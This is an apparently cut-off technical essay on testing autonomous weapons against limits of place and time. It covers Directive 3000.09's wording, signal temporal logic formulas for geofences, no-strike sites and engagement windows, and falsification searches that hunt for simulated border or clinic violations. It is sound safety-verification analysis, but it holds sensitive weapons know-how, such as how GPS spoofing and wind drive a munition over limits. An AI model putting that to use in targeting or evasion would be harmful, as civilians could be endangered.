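# Geofences, no-strike lists and engagement windows as testable failure conditions for autonomous weapons

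## Limits of place and time on a weapon, and how simulated failures are searched for

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The US military uses nearly the same definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Armed forces limit where, near what and for how long such a weapon may strike. A commander marks out an operating area, the region inside which the weapon may attack, and one edge of it may run along an international border. A geofence is a boundary, stored as coordinates, that a vehicle or weapon must not cross or must not strike across. The operating area often contains protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, which the command keeps on a no-strike list. Permission to strike usually expires too, and the period during which it is valid is the engagement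 window.

Limits on where and when a weapon may strike appeal to testers because a computer can check them. It is easy to calculate whether a weapon landed east of a line, but hard to score whether it was used with good judgment. A tester can write the limit as a formula, simulate the weapon's flight under wind, jamming and bad data, and have a program search for flights that break the formula. It is harder to judge how much this improves safety, since a weapon can stay within every boundary and still kill the wrong people.

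### Why law and policy want a box and a clock

The law of war puts its duties on the people who plan and order an attack. They must direct it at a military objective. They must not launch it if they expect civilian harm that is excessive against the military gain they anticipate. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, they must also call an attack off when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. (The United States signed the protocol and never ratified it, though it accepts the core rules as customary law.)

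These judgments concern particular people in a particular place at a particular hour. A commander who finds a valley empty at dawn knows little about the same valley at noon, and nothing about the next valley. This hardly matters with an artillery shell, which lands only a minute or two after the order. A loitering munition, which flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, can strike half an hour or more after the order, and the commander's knowledge becomes outdated while it flies.

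Limits on place and time narrow the gap between what a commander knows at launch and what the weapon encounters. A munition that cruises at 100 km/h for half an hour could come down anywhere within 50 km of its launch point, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. Confining it to a rectangle of 20 by 10 km leaves the commander 200 square kilometres to know about, roughly a fortieth as much. Shortening the half hour to ten minutes leaves less time for a column of refugees to drive in.

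Governments and humanitarian bodies that disagree about much else on autonomous weapons agree on limiting where and when they operate. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new binding rules that would, among other things, limit the duration and geographical scope of their use. The US government opposes a ban and rejects any fixed level of human control. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes the US position, human judgment over force requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but does not require manual control. On that view, setting the area and time window is a large part of what the human contributes, because nobody may be watching when the weapon strikes.

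A weapon can stay within its limits of place and time and still harm civilians, since an area of 200 square kilometres can contain a town. If it destroys a bus in the middle of its area at minute twelve, it has broken neither limit. Destroying a tank fifty metres outside the area does break a limit, though it may harm no civilian. Boundary tests therefore measure whether the weapon obeys the commander's order about place and time, which is only part of whether it acts lawfully. National borders are a special case, because a strike in another country is a grave matter whoever it hits. In a letter questioning the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that US forces could lose access, basing or overflight rights after an incident, and that adversaries might provoke one for this reason by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

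### Directive 3000.09, from 2012 to 2026

The main American rule is a Pentagon policy order, Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), limited engagements in time but not in place. Testing had to ensure that a weapon completed its engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that could not do so had to break off or get further human input before continuing. If an autonomous weapon needed approval from senior officials, they had to confirm that its design met this requirement before formal development began.

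On 25 January 2023 the Pentagon replaced the 2012 text with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which widened the clause on completing engagements. Engagements must now finish within a "timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints, consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do this must terminate the engagement or obtain more operator input, a duty carried over almost unchanged from 2012. The geographic limit is new, as is the open phrase about other constraints, which could cover, for example, a minimum distance from a school. The official announcement, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), stressed what stayed the same, above all the duty of commanders and operators to act with appropriate care and under the law of war.

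In 2012 the Pentagon promised that testing would "ensure" these properties, but in 2023 it promised "sufficient confidence" in them. The newer wording is more realistic, because no finite number of tests could have delivered the earlier promise, but it is also less precise, because the clause gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and also the writing of concrete, testable requirements for every part of a weapon that does not use AI. A geofence that compares coordinates fits that description well, but an image classifier that has to recognize a clinic from the air does not.

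Both versions require weapons to function against adaptive adversaries, and the later one adds that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". This wording helps set limits on a simulated test, which could fairly include a jammer as strong as an enemy could really field, but not one of unlimited power. The 2012 version also gives testers a usable list of problems to simulate. It traces failures to jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals), other enemy action and unforeseen situations on the battlefield, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, quoted when the directive came out. The directive exists to prevent an "unintended engagement", which is force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A weapon that hits the right truck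 but wrecks the clinic beside it can therefore still count as a failure.

This clause doesn't specify the size of the area or the length of the window. Someone has to supply a polygon and a number of minutes for each mission, and testing the weapon against them is useful only to the extent that those values are well chosen. The Pentagon wrote that engagements must be *completed* within the limits, so on a literal reading, a weapon that starts its dive inside the window but hits after it closes breaks the rule.

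Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive covers only the Department of Defense, which leaves out the CIA, an active participant in the use of armed drones. The directive also excludes mines, unguided munitions and weapons that an operator steers by hand. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, fall under the clause on time and place but are exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been largely unforthcoming about how it applies the policy to particular weapons, so outsiders can check little of this.

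An update to the 2023 directive is due and may be late. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11 (the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). It ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, consistent with the early September date in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new text had been publicly reported by 7 October. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must tell the defense committees of Congress about any change within 30 days. If the directive was issued on the deadline, the committees should have been told by 3 October, though the public might learn of it later.

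Most of the argument over the revision has been about definitions. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called for updating the existing definitions but otherwise keeping them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, went further and proposed treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the clause on time and place would presumably apply to that software even when it runs only on servers, and testers would have to check the limits there as well as on the munition.

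The public text of NSPM-11 does not change the clause on time and place. It orders the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also gives the defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI, and those methods could matter more for boundary testing than the definitions do. The joint targeting doctrine, a separate document, has already changed. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the version the Pentagon approved in April envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice drifts toward monitoring, the duty to ask the operator would offer less protection, and more would depend on the limits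 a commander enters before launch.

### Writing a limit as a formula

Simulated testing begins with a trace, a time-stamped record of the positions, speeds, messages and events in one simulated run. One row might give a time of 412 seconds, a position 17.30 km east and 4.15 km north of a reference point, a speed of 28 m/s, a working radio link and no event. The event testers care about most is the strike commitment, after which the weapon will hit. This is the release of a bomb or the final dive of a loitering munition. Until then, an operator or the onboard software can still call off the attack.

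Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for stating what measured quantities must do over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "distance to the border is at least 0". Testers join these with *and*, *or*, *not* and *if*, and add time operators. Each time operator can take an interval, written here as running from *a* to *b*.

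| Operator | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds at every moment between *a* and *b* from now | For the whole flight, the munition stays west of the border |
| eventually φ | φ holds at one moment or more between *a* and *b* from now | Within 60 seconds, the munition has turned for home |
| φ until ψ | ψ comes true between *a* and *b* from now, and φ holds up to that moment | No dive until an approval arrives |
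| once φ | φ held at one moment or more between *a* and *b* ago | An approval arrived during the last 30 minutes |
| φ since ψ | ψ held at some moment between *a* and *b* ago, and φ has held ever since | The radio link has stayed up since the approval |

*Until* is less innocent than it looks. In its standard form it demands that ψ really does come true. A munition that receives no approval and never dives, which is exactly what the commander would want, therefore fails "no dive until an approval arrives". For permissions testers either use a weaker version of *until*, which drops that demand, or turn the sentence around with an operator about the past:

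always (commitment → once[0, 30 min] approval)

The arrow means "if … then". At any moment of the flight, if the munition commits to a strike, an approval must have arrived in the previous 30 minutes.

### Robustness, a score in place of a verdict

A pass or fail result gives a search program little information. A flight that stayed 400 m from the border and one that stayed 4 m from it both pass, though the second is the one to investigate. Robustness is a number that is positive when a trace satisfies a formula and negative when the trace breaks it, and its size measures by how much. The robustness of a comparison is its margin. *Not* flips the sign, *and* takes the smaller of the two scores, and *or* takes the larger. *Always* takes the smallest score over the interval, and *eventually* takes the largest.

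In two invented flights along a border, a tester records the munition's signed distance to the border in metres, positive on the permitted side and negative beyond it. On the first flight, four successive readings are 420, 180, 95 and 240. The robustness of the formula "always at least 0" is the smallest reading, +95 m. On the second flight, in a stronger wind, the readings are 410, 90, −16 and 130, so the robustness is −16 m, which means the munition broke the limit by 16 m. The formula "eventually at least 300 m" would still hold on the second flight, with a robustness of 410 − 300 = 110 m.

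The score has three weaknesses. It is a margin in whatever unit the tester measured, and it does not reflect how likely the flight is or how many people it would hurt. If a formula joins a margin of 95 metres and a margin of 40 seconds with *and*, the result is 40, the smaller number, so testers have to rescale the quantities first, and their choice of scale affects what the search finds. The score can also miss violations that happen between readings. At 28 m/s, a munition sampled once a second travels 28 m between readings and can clip the corner of a forbidden zone without producing a negative reading.

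A formula with an *if* can hold simply because its condition is never met. "If the munition commits, it is inside its area" holds on every flight where the munition never commits. A search that keeps producing such flights yields perfect scores but no information about strikes. The tester has to steer the search toward flights that contain a strike, for example by placing targets where the munition will find them.

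### Searching for the run that fails

Falsification is the automated search for a simulated run that breaks a stated formula. The tester first sets a range for each disturbance that may vary: wind, satellite position error, message delay and target movement. The program picks a value for each, runs the simulator and computes the robustness of the formula on the recorded trace. An optimizer, which searches for low scores without seeing how they are produced, then uses the scores so far to propose new disturbances. The program repeats this until a score drops below zero or the budget of runs is used up.

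A search against the border formula might go as follows, with invented numbers. A wind of 4 m/s toward the border and a position error of 5 m give a score of +95 m, as in the first of the two flights above. The optimizer doubles the wind to 8 m/s, and the score falls to +40 m. It then keeps the wind at 8 m/s and raises the position error to 20 m, which gives +25 m. Finally, it raises the wind to 11 m/s and gets −16 m, the second flight. After four runs the tester has a specific failure to replay. Blind sampling might have needed thousands of runs if the munition crosses the border only when strong wind and a large position error occur together.

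A negative score is solid evidence that the simulated weapon crosses the limit under those conditions. How strongly it indicates that the real weapon would do the same depends on how faithful the simulator is. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. The optimizer may have stopped at a point where small changes no longer lower the score, or the list of disturbances may omit the one that would break the real weapon, such as a spoofed satellite signal that nobody thought to simulate. How far an empty search supports the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence" depends on the list of disturbances and their ranges, so a reviewer should ask for both before looking at the number of runs.

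Plain falsification ignores likelihood. Within the permitted ranges, it treats a stiff breeze and the worst gale of the century as equally good ways to reach a negative score. Adaptive stress testing looks instead for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Researchers developed it in the 2010s to test software that keeps aircraft from colliding. It also needs a probability model for the disturbances. The search moves through a flight step by step, often using a reinforcement learning algorithm to choose the next disturbance. Each choice adds the logarithm of its probability to a running total, so improbable choices lower the total more. A flight that ends without a failure receives a further penalty, which is larger the further the flight was from failing. The sequence with the highest total is the most likely failure that the search has found.

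Suppose gusts follow a bell curve, so that the natural logarithm of a gust's probability falls by half the square of its size in standard deviations. One gust of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 16 / 2 = 8, while four gusts in a row of 1.5 standard deviations lower it by a total of 4 × 2.25 / 2 = 4.5. If either pattern, with calm air otherwise, drives the munition over the border, falsification may return whichever it finds first. Adaptive stress testing should return the four smaller gusts, which are about 33 times as probable (e to the power 3.5). This helps answer a program manager who objects that the failure is contrived.

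The results then depend on the probability model. A tester can build one for wind from weather records, but no such records exist for jamming or spoofing, and an enemy does not act at random. An enemy who understands the weapon will choose the moment that suits him, which may be one that has almost no probability in the model. Plain falsification over everything an enemy could practicably do therefore suits the deliberate manipulation that Gallego warned about better, while adaptive stress testing suits weather, sensor noise and ordinary breakdowns.

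### An invented example: the clinic and the border

In an invented example, a commander launches a loitering munition with an operating area that extends 20 km from west to east and 10 km from south to north. The coordinates *x* and *y* are distances in kilometres from the west and south edges. The border with a neighbouring country runs along the east edge, at *x* = 20. A clinic inside the area is on the no-strike list, and the command's map stores its outline as a polygon. During the 30-minute authorization, the munition finds one target and makes one strike, and the impact point is 35 m outside the clinic's outline.

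A tester can now write the limits as three conditions: the munition always stays inside the rectangle, it commits only during the 30 minutes, and the impact point lies outside the clinic's outline. The strike satisfies all three, and the robustness of the clinic formula is +35 m. These conditions don't cover whether anyone in the clinic is hurt, which depends on the weapon's collateral effects radius, the hazard distance that US planners use for a chosen level of acceptable harm. The strike also passes by a small margin, since a search program needs to find only 35 m of wind drift and position error toward the clinic to produce a direct hit.

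## The view that boundaries in space can be written exactly

When a commander draws an operating area as a list of corner points, deciding whether a weapon is inside it takes only geometry. On this view, limits of place are the part of a weapon's orders that engineers can test with the least dispute. The tester needs the coordinates of the boundary, the coordinates of the weapon and a rule for comparing them. OpenJAUS's *AddNoGoZone*, a message format for unmanned vehicles, already transmits the boundary of a forbidden zone as a list of corner points, along with a request number. The comparison rule comes from work on temporal logic in the 2000s, and drone researchers now use it routinely for no-fly zones.

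### Signed distance as robustness

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defines a signed distance between any point and any region. It is the shortest distance from the point to the region's boundary, with a minus sign if the point lies outside the region.

For a polygon, a program first finds the point on each edge that is closest to the weapon. With the weapon at P and an edge that runs from A to B, the closest point is

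On a straight geofence edge from A to B, the point nearest to a position P is A + t (B − A), where t = (P − A) · (B − A) / |B − A|², with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

The program finds the point on each edge closest to a point P, using a cut-off to keep the result on the edge itself. The shortest of the distances from P to these points is the distance to the boundary. To get the sign of that distance, the program draws a ray from P in any direction and counts how many edges the ray crosses. An odd number means P is inside.

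In the invented operating area of 20 by 10 km, a munition 17.30 km from the west edge and 4.15 km from the south edge is 2.70 km from the east edge and 5.85 km from the north edge. The east edge is nearest, so the munition's signed distance is +2.70 km. Complicated boundaries also take little computing time. Checking a 30-minute flight, with one reading per second, against a border with 5,000 corner points takes 9 million edge calculations, which an ordinary laptop finishes in about a second.

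For a protected site, the permitted side is the outside, so the tester flips the sign. Suppose the clinic's outline is a rectangle, 60 m from west to east and 40 m from south to north, and the munition lands 35 m east of the middle of the east wall. Its signed distance from the clinic is +35 m.

The signed distance can serve as robustness without any conversion. In ordinary temporal logic, the statement "the weapon is in region S" is true or false. Fainekos and Pappas replace that true-or-false value with the signed distance and combine the distances by the smallest-and-largest rules from the previous section. They prove that the resulting score never overstates the margin. If a flight scores +35 m, every other flight that stays less than 35 m away from it at each moment satisfies the formula too.

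With this guarantee, engineers can sometimes prove compliance without searching for failures. Pant, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Co-design of Control and Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs with Signal Temporal Logic*, first calculated the largest error a drone's controller could make in following a planned path. They then restricted the planner to paths with enough robustness to absorb that error. As long as the calculated error bound holds, the drone cannot enter the no-fly zone.

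Weapon makers seldom give a hard bound of this kind. They usually quote the circular error probable, the radius within which half the shots land. If that radius is 10 m and the errors follow a bell curve in each direction, about 1 shot in 5,000 lands more than 35 m from its aimpoint. A shot aimed 35 m from the clinic is therefore very likely to miss it, but not guaranteed to.

A graded score also helps when a machine has to learn the limits. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) trained drone controllers on formulas for geofences, altitude and similar rules. When the training reward measured how far the drone was from breaking a rule, the controller committed no violations in the absence of attacks. When the reward registered only pass or fail, violations exceeded 25%. The experiment concerned training, but a search program used in testing benefits from margins for the same reason.

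The way a tester writes the polygon affects the size of the score, even when it doesn't affect the sign. If a weapon lands 30 m east and 30 m north of the clinic's north-east corner, the straight-line distance is about 42 m. A tester may instead describe the outside of the clinic as "east of the east wall, or north of the north wall, or west of the west wall, or south of the south wall". The score for an "or" condition is the largest of its margins, which here is 30 m. Pant and colleagues measure distance along whichever axis has the larger gap, which also gives 30 m. All three methods show that the weapon missed the building, but two test reports can give margins that differ by about 12 m for the same impact.

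### Four formulas

A tester can cover most orders about location with four formulas, each using the signed distance to a polygon. The trace must record the weapon's position, its commitment and its impact.

**The area formula** keeps the weapon inside its box.

always (position in operating area)

The weapon must be inside its operating area at every moment of the flight, so a single moment outside it determines the score for the whole flight.

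**The strike formula** concerns where the weapon lands.

always (commitment → eventually[0, 60 s] (impact and impact point in operating area))

The formula requires that whenever the weapon commits to a strike, it hits the ground within 60 seconds at a point inside the operating area. This suits a glide bomb better than the area formula, because an aircraft may properly release the bomb from outside the area. An event such as a commitment has no distance, so software gives it a very large positive number when it happens and a very large negative one when it does not. For a flight with one strike that lands in time, the score then equals the signed distance from the impact point to the area's boundary. If the munition breaks up in its dive and the simulator records no impact, the flight counts as a violation. A tester who wants to ignore such cases can write "always (impact → impact point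 in operating area)" instead.

**The site formula** covers the no-strike list.

always (impact → (outside site 1 and outside site 2 and … and outside site n))

The formula requires every impact to be outside every listed site. Because *and* takes the smallest score, the robustness is the distance from the impact to the nearest site. An impact 35 m from the clinic, 610 m from a mosque and 1,240 m from a school scores +35 m. The tester can extend the list without changing the rest of the formula, and each new site can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. However, the score gives a search program information only about the nearest site. With 200 sites on the list, the program may search around only one of them, so a careful tester runs separate searches for the sites that matter most.

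The formula is exact only for the sites on the no-strike list. If the list fails to load, the weapon gets a perfect score on every strike, because under the definitions of Fainekos and Pappas the smallest element of an empty set is plus infinity.

**The border formula** is the shortest.

always (position on the home side of the border)

In the invented example, the border runs along the east edge of the operating area, so any flight that satisfies the area formula also satisfies the border formula. The two formulas are still worth keeping separate, because crossing the border is much more serious than straying over the north edge. The border formula must also hold while the munition flies to its area, and after the engagement ends until the munition comes down.

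If the launcher stands 8 km west of the operating area, every flight breaks the area formula at the moment of launch. The tester has to start the rule at arrival, so that it requires the munition to stay in the area once it has entered. Rozier, in *Specification*, a paper on writing requirements for aircraft and other autonomous systems, recommends a routine check that can catch errors like this. Before testing anything, an engineer checks that each formula can be satisfied by some behaviour, that its negation can be too, and that some behaviour can satisfy all the formulas for one system together. The area formula fails this check if the engineer includes the launch point among the conditions.

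A tester can often rule out a violation hidden between two readings. Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, worked out when the readings are enough. The tester needs an upper limit on how far the weapon can move between readings. If the score of the sampled flight is larger than that limit, the continuous flight satisfies an *always* formula as well. (Formulas with deadlines need a further condition, that enough readings fall inside each time interval.)

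In the border flight that scored +95 m, the munition flew at 28 m/s with one reading per second, so it travelled only 28 m between readings and cannot have crossed the border between them. A score of +20 m would not rule out a crossing, so the tester would repeat the simulation with ten readings per second, which cuts the distance between readings to 2.8 m. The calculation must use ground speed with the strongest tailwind that the test allows.

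*Temporal Logic Robustness for General Signal Classes* shows that the computed robustness also depends significantly on how software fills the gaps between readings. Most tools join the readings with straight lines. If a munition flies a turn of 150 m radius at 28 m/s and its position is recorded every 5 seconds, the straight line cuts the corner by up to 16 m, so a munition that crosses the border during the turn may appear to have stayed inside.

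### The keep-out-zone study on UxAS

Researchers have tried this kind of search on UxAS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory program that assigns tasks to unmanned aircraft and plans their routes. Participants from industry, universities and government applied formal methods to it at a summer programme in 2017. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues presented one project's results at a NASA symposium in April 2018 in *Application of Falsification Methods on the UxAS System*, alongside a paper, *Experience Report* (Tuncali, Hoxha and colleagues, 2018).

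A mission scenario in their set-up lists the available vehicles, the regions where they may operate and the keep-out zones. UxAS turns the scenario into waypoints, and a simulator called AMASE flies the vehicles along them. The researchers wrote one rule for each keep-out zone and joined the rules with *and*:

always (in zone → eventually[0, 10] not in zone)

The formula means that whenever a vehicle is in the zone, it leaves within 10 time units. A second group of formulas covers the tasks, such as searching an area, and each has its own measure of how nearly the vehicles have completed the task.

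The diagram of the test shows a vehicle among the zones, with a start point, an end point, a speed and an altitude. The vehicle is subject to wind and has a GPS signal. The falsification tool S-TaLiRo searched over the disturbances. Its method comes from *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, and is a random walk through the possible inputs that favours those with lower robustness.

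The search found a falsification, which was shown in a recorded simulation. UxAS received the zones as inputs, and the tool needed only to run the software and record the flights, without knowing how it worked inside. Both facts support the view that spatial limits are well suited to testing. However, the slides do not give the number of simulated flights the search took, so the difficulty of finding the failure is unknown. The full specification also joined the zone rules to the task rules with *and*, so a search could succeed by breaking either part. Searching on the zone rules alone would test the zones specifically. The vehicles were surveillance drones, and the test involved no weapons.

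The researchers then proposed replacing the 10 in the formula with an unknown and having the tool look for its value. The tester then learns how long a vehicle can be made to linger in a zone, which is more informative than a yes or no about 10. A tester can use the same method to look for the largest margin by which the munition always clears the border, and a commander can use that margin to decide how far back to draw the line.

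### What a ten-unit tolerance permits

Unlike a plain ban on entering the zone, the UxAS rule allows a vehicle to enter if it leaves within 10 time units. Since the interval starts at zero, a vehicle that is already outside meets the deadline at once, so the rule simplifies to "always (eventually[0, 10] not in zone)". At each moment, its score is the greatest distance outside the zone that the vehicle reaches in the next 10 time units, and the score for the flight is the smallest of these values.

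Suppose time is measured in seconds and a drone flies at 15 m/s straight across a long zone 120 m wide. The drone is inside for 8 seconds and at the midpoint is 60 m from either side. The plain ban gives a score of −60 m, a clear violation. Under the tolerant rule, the worst 10 seconds start one second before entry and end one second after exit, when the drone is 15 m outside, so the score is +15 m, a comfortable pass.

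The tolerant rule also allows a vehicle to spend nearly the whole flight inside a zone, as long as it leaves for an instant every 9 seconds. A tester can prevent this by also requiring a vehicle that leaves a zone to stay out for the next five minutes. Some tolerance is sensible for a surveillance drone that gets blown off course, but 10 seconds may be enough for a loitering munition to find a target and dive on it.

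Fainekos and Pappas evaluate deadlines only over the moments in the record, so a simulation that stops too early can wrongly get a negative score. If a munition enters a zone and hits the ground there 3 seconds later, the record has no later moment outside the zone, and the score is rightly negative. If the simulation merely ends 3 seconds after entry, the score is also negative, even though the munition still had 7 seconds to leave. The tester should run every simulation past the last deadline.

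### One order, several formulas

An order such as "stay clear of the clinic" does not specify what the munition must not do there. Suppose the munition approaches the clinic from the west, passes over the middle of the building in a 45-degree dive and lands 35 m beyond the east wall. It crosses the west wall at a height of 95 m and the east wall at 35 m.

| What the order might mean | Formula | Score |
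|---|---|---|
| Do not strike it | always (impact → outside the outline) | +35 m |
| Do not fly over it | always (outside the outline) | −20 m |
| Do not stay over it for more than 10 seconds | always (eventually[0, 10 s] outside the outline) | +35 m |
| Do not fly over it lower than 30 m | always (outside the outline or height at least 30 m) | +2.5 m |

The score of −20 m comes from the munition's path along the building's midline, 20 m from the north and south walls. The +2.5 m comes from a point just past the east wall, where the munition is 2.5 m outside the outline and 32.5 m high. The position rule used in the example so far, that the impact point lies outside the clinic, holds with a margin of 35 m. Whether the flight complied with the commander's instruction depends on which row the commander meant.

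Military airspace terms do not settle what a boundary forbids. *Prefix*, a list of machine-readable codes for the airspace measures of US joint doctrine, describes a restricted operations zone as airspace reserved for specific activities, in which "one or more airspace uses" are restricted. A tester who receives only the polygon cannot tell which uses. A zone that keeps aircraft out of the path of friendly artillery forbids flight but does not limit what a bomb may hit. Drones may fly over a hospital on a no-strike list, but they may not strike it.

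Written boundaries often omit height, and a two-dimensional fence cannot detect a drone that flies too low. Dash and colleagues tested a drone that circled at 30 m under three rules: respect the geofence, stay within an operating boundary of 10 m, and stay above 25 m. Ten seconds into one flight, they fed it false GPS signals. An existing recovery program kept the drone from crashing, but the drone broke the geofence and the operating boundary. In another flight, they disturbed the gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation. The recovery program again prevented a crash, but the drone continued at 15 m, which broke the altitude rule.

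A minimum-altitude rule for a weapon needs an exception that a camera drone's does not, because the weapon has to descend to strike. Under "always at least 300 m high", every successful attack would be a violation, so the rule has to stop applying when the weapon commits to a strike.

False GPS signals also make it important to specify which position the formula uses. A simulator tracks both the weapon's true position and the position its navigation system calculates. Under spoofing the two can differ by kilometres, and a munition can fly over a neighbouring country while its navigation system places it inside its area. A test of where the weapon really goes has to use the true position. A formula on the calculated position tests only whether the guidance software keeps the weapon inside the fence according to its sensor data. Both tests are worth running, and a report should state which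 one produced the score.

Some boundaries move with the objects they protect. Pant and colleagues, for example, require two drones to stay at least 0.2 m apart at every moment. Signed distance can handle such a rule if the trace records the moving object's position, but the rule must also specify when the distance is measured. Suppose an order forbids strikes within 500 m of a friendly convoy driving at 10 m/s, and a munition with a 20-second dive commits to a point on the road 600 m ahead of the convoy. By impact, the convoy has driven 200 m and is 400 m from that point. The strike therefore satisfies the rule by 100 m if distance is measured at commitment, but violates it by 100 m if distance is measured at impact. Measuring at impact protects the convoy better, but the weapon can comply only if it can predict where the convoy will be.

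Even a fixed list of corner points doesn't fully define a boundary, because an east-west edge between two points might follow a parallel of latitude or the shortest route over the ground, which bulges toward the pole. For a 20 km edge at latitude 35 degrees, the two lines are about 5.5 m apart in the middle. The gap grows with the square of the length, so on a 200 km border segment it is about 550 m. A tester can remove this ambiguity with one sentence in the order, or with more corner points.

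A boundary is testable under any of these choices. Once someone has picked a formula, two programs will agree on whether a given flight breaks it, except when the impact falls exactly on the line. That case scores zero, which Pant and colleagues treat as inconclusive and other researchers count as a pass. If the formula is wrong, the programs will still agree, but they will be checking a different rule from the one intended.

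### From plain language to a formula

Writing formulas takes more effort than checking them. Rozier describes a project on automated air traffic control in which people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for less than 10 hours of automatic checking. A larger version took more than 1,000 person-hours for 1,620 checks that averaged about five minutes each, or about 135 hours of computing. Those inputs included models of the system as well as formulas, so the figures overstate the effort of writing the formulas alone. Still, a commander who draws up a new area for each mission does not have 100 hours to prepare it.

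One option is to have a language model do the translation. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a spoken-style instruction into an STL formula, then plans a drone's route to satisfy it while avoiding obstacles and no-fly zones. The team trained a small model on 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas and tested it on another 4,000. It produced exactly the expected formula for 98.0% of the test sentences, compared with 45.2% for the same model without that training, working only from instructions in its prompt.

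At 98.0% accuracy, about 80 of the 4,000 formulas were wrong. The accuracy figure does not distinguish between kinds of error. Somebody will notice and fix a formula with a syntax error because it will not run, but a formula with the wrong deadline will run and test the wrong thing.

Exact matching counts an equivalent formula written in a different form as an error, which makes the score too low. It also allows only one correct formula per sentence, but the clinic order has at least four. The 4,000 test pairs came from the same synthetic collection as the training pairs, so the score shows little about how well the model would handle a hurried order in military shorthand.

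Ping and colleagues also handle instructions that no route can satisfy. Software identifies the conflicting parts of the formula, the language model selects whether to relax a time limit or a condition of the task, and an optimizer calculates by how much. Rules about obstacles and no-fly zones never enter this step, so the model cannot loosen them to make a mission possible. That is a sensible design for a weapon too, but it protects only rules labeled as safety rules. If the translation step turns "stay clear of the clinic" into an ordinary route preference, the repair step can relax it.

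Human experts may not translate requirements into formal logic reliably either. At the end of their UxAS talk, Tuncali and colleagues invited the audience to take a survey testing whether formal methods specialists can write correct temporal logic formulas from plain language. Rozier notes that when software extracts formulas from English, it is hard to measure how closely they match what the designer intended.

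A falsification tool can help here too, because it can search for disagreements between formulas as easily as for violations. The tester writes a formula for each candidate reading of an order, and the tool looks for a simulated flight that satisfies one and breaks another. The dive over the clinic's roof is such a flight. A commander can watch it and say whether the order allowed it, without knowing any temporal logic. If the order allowed the dive, the tester can drop the formula that bans flying over the building, and if it didn't, the other three formulas don't fully capture the order.

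## Engagement windows and loitering authorizations as timed formulas

Checking a time limit takes even simpler arithmetic than checking a geographic limit, because a moment is a single number and a boundary is a list of points. A time limit can still be hard to test, because the order that sets it may not specify when the clock starts, whose clock counts, or which event has to happen before time runs out.

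### From a fixed window to a permission that can lapse

The simplest order allows strikes between two times of day. If each row of the trace includes a clock reading, the tester can write:

always (commitment → clock between 06:00 and 06:30)

The score for a strike is the number of seconds between its commitment and the nearer end of the window.

A loitering munition more often has permission to strike for a set time after an approval, as in "strike only within 30 minutes of the last authorization". The formula always (commitment → once[0, 30 min] approval) expresses this rule, including renewals. If the commander approves again at minute 20, the permission lasts until minute 50.

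This formula gives the right verdict but is a poor guide for a search program. An approval is an event with no margin of its own, so a strike at minute 29 scores the same as a strike at minute 5. The tester can fix this by having the simulator record the age of the latest approval, with a very large value if there has been none:

always (commitment → age of last approval at most 1,800 s)

The verdicts are the same, but a strike 1,790 seconds after approval now scores +10 s. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) writes deadlines in a similar way. It attaches a clock reading to each event and compares the readings, for example to require that no file stays open for more than 90 seconds.

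A commander may also withdraw an approval early. The *once* formula ignores withdrawals, so the tester needs *since*:

always (commitment → (no withdrawal since[0, 30 min] approval))

Suppose an approval arrives at 0 s and a withdrawal at 900 s, and the munition commits at 1,200 s. This strike satisfies the *once* formula but violates the *since* formula. If the commander approves again at 1,000 s, it satisfies both.

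The definition of *since* can matter when an approval and a withdrawal fall in the same row of the trace. Bensalem and colleagues check the first condition only *after* the moment when the second one held, as do Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) in *RTAMT*, which describes a software library for computing STL scores. The approval therefore stands. A cautious tester replaces "approval" with "approval and no withdrawal", so that a tie counts against the strike.

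Bensalem and colleagues also have a formula under which a program may close a file only once each time it opens it. The same pattern limits a drone with several munitions to one strike per approval:

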